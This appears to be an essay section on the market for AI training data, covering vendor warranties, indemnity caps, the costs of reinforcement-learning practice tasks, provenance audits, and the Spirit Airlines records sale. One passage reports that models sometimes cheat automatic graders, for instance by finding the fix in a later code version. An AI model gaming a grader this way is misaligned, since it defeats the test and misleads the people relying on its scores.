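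Scale AI's terms give customers 60 days to report that the software does not match its documentation. Scale then has 60 days to fix it or refund unused fees. This covers the software, and customers must judge the accuracy of the labels themselves. Scale limits its liability to six months' fees, except in cases such as fraud, and forbids customers from using its services to benchmark Scale. A large customer may still get stronger protection, because individual order forms override the general terms and could include accuracy targets.

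Lawyers have drafted somewhat stronger terms in a template called the *AI Training Data License Agreement*. The buyer has a fixed number of days to report a serious defect and identify the affected files, and the two sides then agree on a replacement, a correction or a lower fee. Of these terms, this comes closest to making payment depend on a test, but it sets no standard for what counts as a defect and gives no formula for the lower fee. By the time the parties disagree, the buyer already has the data and the seller has probably been paid.

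### Guarantees of origin

Sellers are more willing to guarantee their right to sell data than its accuracy. The Terms.Law memo *AI and Data Licensing* describes the minimum a buyer should ask for as a promise that the seller owns the data or may license it. An indemnity goes further by promising to cover the other side's losses if a third party sues.

How much a buyer can learn from an indemnity depends on its limit. Suppose a vendor sells a dataset for $100,000, and there is a 20% chance that someone else owns the data and wins $1 million from the buyer. With an unlimited indemnity, the vendor would expect to pay $200,000, so it would not sell. If its liability is capped at the fee, as under Defined.ai's terms, it would expect to pay at most $20,000 and still gain at least $80,000. A vendor with sound rights would willingly give either indemnity, so the buyer learns little about the vendor's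 rights from the capped one.

Buyers care about where data comes from because mistakes about it can be expensive. Jia and colleagues point out that Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle a privacy case in Texas and $725 million to settle another over Cambridge Analytica. Together, these settlements are worth about three times as much as all the training-data deals in their collection that have a public price. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over its use of pirated books. A buyer may see a batch of inaccurate records as a minor problem compared with losses on this scale.

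### Repeat business and practice tasks

Vendors of made-to-order data can win more contracts by doing good work, and buyers can test the work before they use it. Barber and Denain studied this for the tasks AI labs use in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and an automatic grader scores its attempts. A task might be to fix a bug in code or build a table in a copy of Excel. Contracts for these tasks are often worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more a quarter.

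A lab that trains on a faulty task can lose far more than the task's price. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the computing cost of training on one task. With 64 attempts of 500,000 words or word fragments each, at $15 per million, one training run spends $480 on the task, and five runs spend $2,400. If the task cost $600 and was faulty, the lab would waste $3,000, and a full refund would return only a fifth of that. All three work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks, and they price computing at what customers pay for it, which is probably more than it costs a lab. But their calculation shows why buyers would rather reject bad data before training on it than claim a refund afterwards.

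Buyers consider a task usable only if a model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. If every attempt gets the same result, the scores don't show which attempts were better, so the model learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

As with Hu and colleagues' test, sound data can be rejected by bad luck when the sample is small. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, it has about a 27% chance of failing all of 64 attempts and about an 8% chance of failing all of 128. A vendor can guard against this by having a second person solve the task without seeing the answer. If that person succeeds, the task is at least possible. Like peer prediction, this check uses one contributor's work to judge another's, but it doesn't affect either one's pay.

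The success rate cannot show whether the grader is measuring the right thing, because models sometimes earn a high score by cheating, for instance by finding the fix in a later version of the code. Interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as a main sign of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

The interviews also include complaints about suppliers. One researcher said that suppliers hastily build copies of websites with AI and that many of the resulting environments are buggy and useless. Another asked how a lab could know that contractors were "not just using LLMs" to write their tasks. These are the opinions of a few buyers and sellers and don't show how often such problems occur. Established vendors charge partly for supervising contractors and checking their work, which some labs now do more of themselves.

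The prospect of repeat business can make a vendor careful even without a warranty. Suppose a vendor earns $100,000 in profit each quarter from a lab and expects four more quarters of business. It could save $100,000 this quarter by letting a language model write the tasks, but it would lose $400,000 in future profit if the lab noticed and left. Cheating is therefore profitable only if the chance of detection is below 25%. A vendor expecting just one more quarter would lose only $100,000, so cheating would be profitable unless the lab was certain to notice.

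A failed startup sells its records once, so it has no future business to protect. A broker such as SimpleClosure would risk many later sales if it passed on fabricated archives, so its reputation partly substitutes for the seller's. This is Akerlof's remedy of brand names, but it works only if buyers can detect bad archives, and a buyer that trains a language model on thousands of sources may not be able to tell which one was poor.

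### Records of where data came from

Sellers can build a reputation more easily if each dataset carries a record of its origin. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information, and more than half of the licence entries that did exist were wrong. A datasheet that copied these entries would mislead a buyer. The audit covered datasets that researchers commonly use, and commercial vendors may keep better records.

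New laws may push developers to ask their data suppliers for better documentation. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, which gives them a reason to demand the same information from suppliers. The law firm Weil (2025) prepared a client questionnaire that covers these disclosures dataset by dataset. However, a general description of a dataset won't show whether individual records are accurate.

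For the Spirit sale, outside experts check the data for privacy rather than accuracy. Under the August drafts, an agent acceptable to Google would remove personal details and certify the result, while keeping the links between records that make the data useful. Google would pay for this work on top of the purchase price. Employees' records drew strong objections, and a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that they were more confidential than customer data but less protected.

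Google then agreed to exclude health data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen with the flight attendants' union. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The price stayed at $10 million even though the contents of the dataset had changed, perhaps because the excluded records had little training value to Google.

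In future, employers may be unable to sell workers' records even after carefully removing personal details. A bill in Washington state would ban such sales, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

### Public exchanges

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas hope that data will eventually have common standards, as grain does. Governments have tried to encourage something similar. The European Union supports "data spaces", shared systems for exchanging data within an industry, and China has state-backed data exchanges in cities such as Shanghai.

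An exchange can standardise contracts, identify the parties and record each transfer, but it cannot easily grade the data, because their value depends on the buyer. *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI website, summarises a study based on 25 interviews and two workshops held in 2025. The study found that quality problems are a major source of friction in data sharing, and that better technical systems alone don't lead organisations to share. Hospital X-rays and news archives raise different legal questions, so one set of trading rules would suit neither well.

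Public data give buyers a free alternative to paid data. Common Crawl, the web archive, held more than 300 billion pages in early 2026. The Protein Data Bank offers protein structures, and European satellites supply images of the Earth. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that free collections like these limit what private sellers can charge. A seller of ordinary web text must offer something better than Common Crawl, such as cleaner records or a clear right to use them.

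### Why payments rarely depend on quality

Jia and colleagues argue that fixed fees weaken the supply of good data because a seller that has already been paid has no financial reason to maintain quality or keep records of consent. This is convincing for a one-off sale of data that the seller is still producing, but less so for an existing archive, because a fixed fee can't change what people wrote years ago. They also overlook renewals, since a publisher that lets its journalism decline during a five-year licence may get a worse deal, or none, when the licence ends.

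Renewals do less to encourage quality when platforms sell other people's work. Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, and Jia and colleagues note that none of this went to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit has a reason to keep its forums useful, but the licence fees give contributors no reason to write carefully.

Quality is also hard to measure, and the evidence from practice tasks suggests that this is a large part of why news archives are licensed for fixed fees. When a lab can easily test a task, it sets minimum standards, rejects failures and pays more for complex work. To price a news archive by quality, it would have to measure the archive's small effect on a large model trained on many other sources. The Shapley methods in the previous section could estimate that effect, but a fixed fee avoids the computation they require and disputes over how to apply them.

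Some buyers also pay for legal safety, which doesn't depend much on how useful the data are. Jia and colleagues marked four of their 73 deals as linked to litigation and infer that the parties were partly trying to avoid a court case. A publisher with strong copyright claims and mediocre data could therefore earn more than the owner of an obscure archive that would improve the model more. This may explain some of the gap between News Corp's fee and the prices of startup archives, though News Corp also owns far more text.

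Another explanation is that the buyer knows more than the seller. In He and colleagues' model, such buyers offer the same terms for good and bad data. Quartz describes publishers in 2023 and 2024 as setting prices without an established market, while buyers knew far better how much they needed the data. But fees for startup archives vary about tenfold, so buyers do not offer everyone the same sum. Nobody has published enough contracts to show whether those differences follow quality or just the company's size and industry.

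In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) offer an explanation that would hold even if quality were easy to measure. Much of what authors write overlaps, so a developer that has bought some authors' work has less need for the rest. Suppose two articles each estimate the same fact with an error variance of 1. If their errors are unrelated, using both cuts the variance to 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.9. A buyer that already has one article would therefore pay little for the other, and each author faces the same problem. In their model, the low price leaves authors with too little reason to invest in quality, and original work suffers most because the developer prefers typical examples. The model assumes one dominant buyer, and Farboodi and colleagues describe parts of the analysis as preliminary.

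Their proposed remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for many creators and divides the royalties. Jia and colleagues suggest a similar plan, in which a buyer would run small training experiments before a sale, use them to predict the benefit to a full-sized model, and base the price on that prediction. They have not built or tested it, and sellers could still tailor their data to the experiments.

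Buyers and sellers are already trying simpler ways to price data. Some publishers now earn money each time an AI system fetches their pages to answer a question, and the search startup ProRata gives publishers half of its product's revenue, according to Quartz. Reddit has discussed a deal with Google and OpenAI in which it would earn more as its data became more valuable to AI answers. Counting how often a system uses a page is far easier than measuring how much the page improved its training. But usage measures demand rather than quality, so an inaccurate page that answers a popular question could earn more than an accurate one that few people need.
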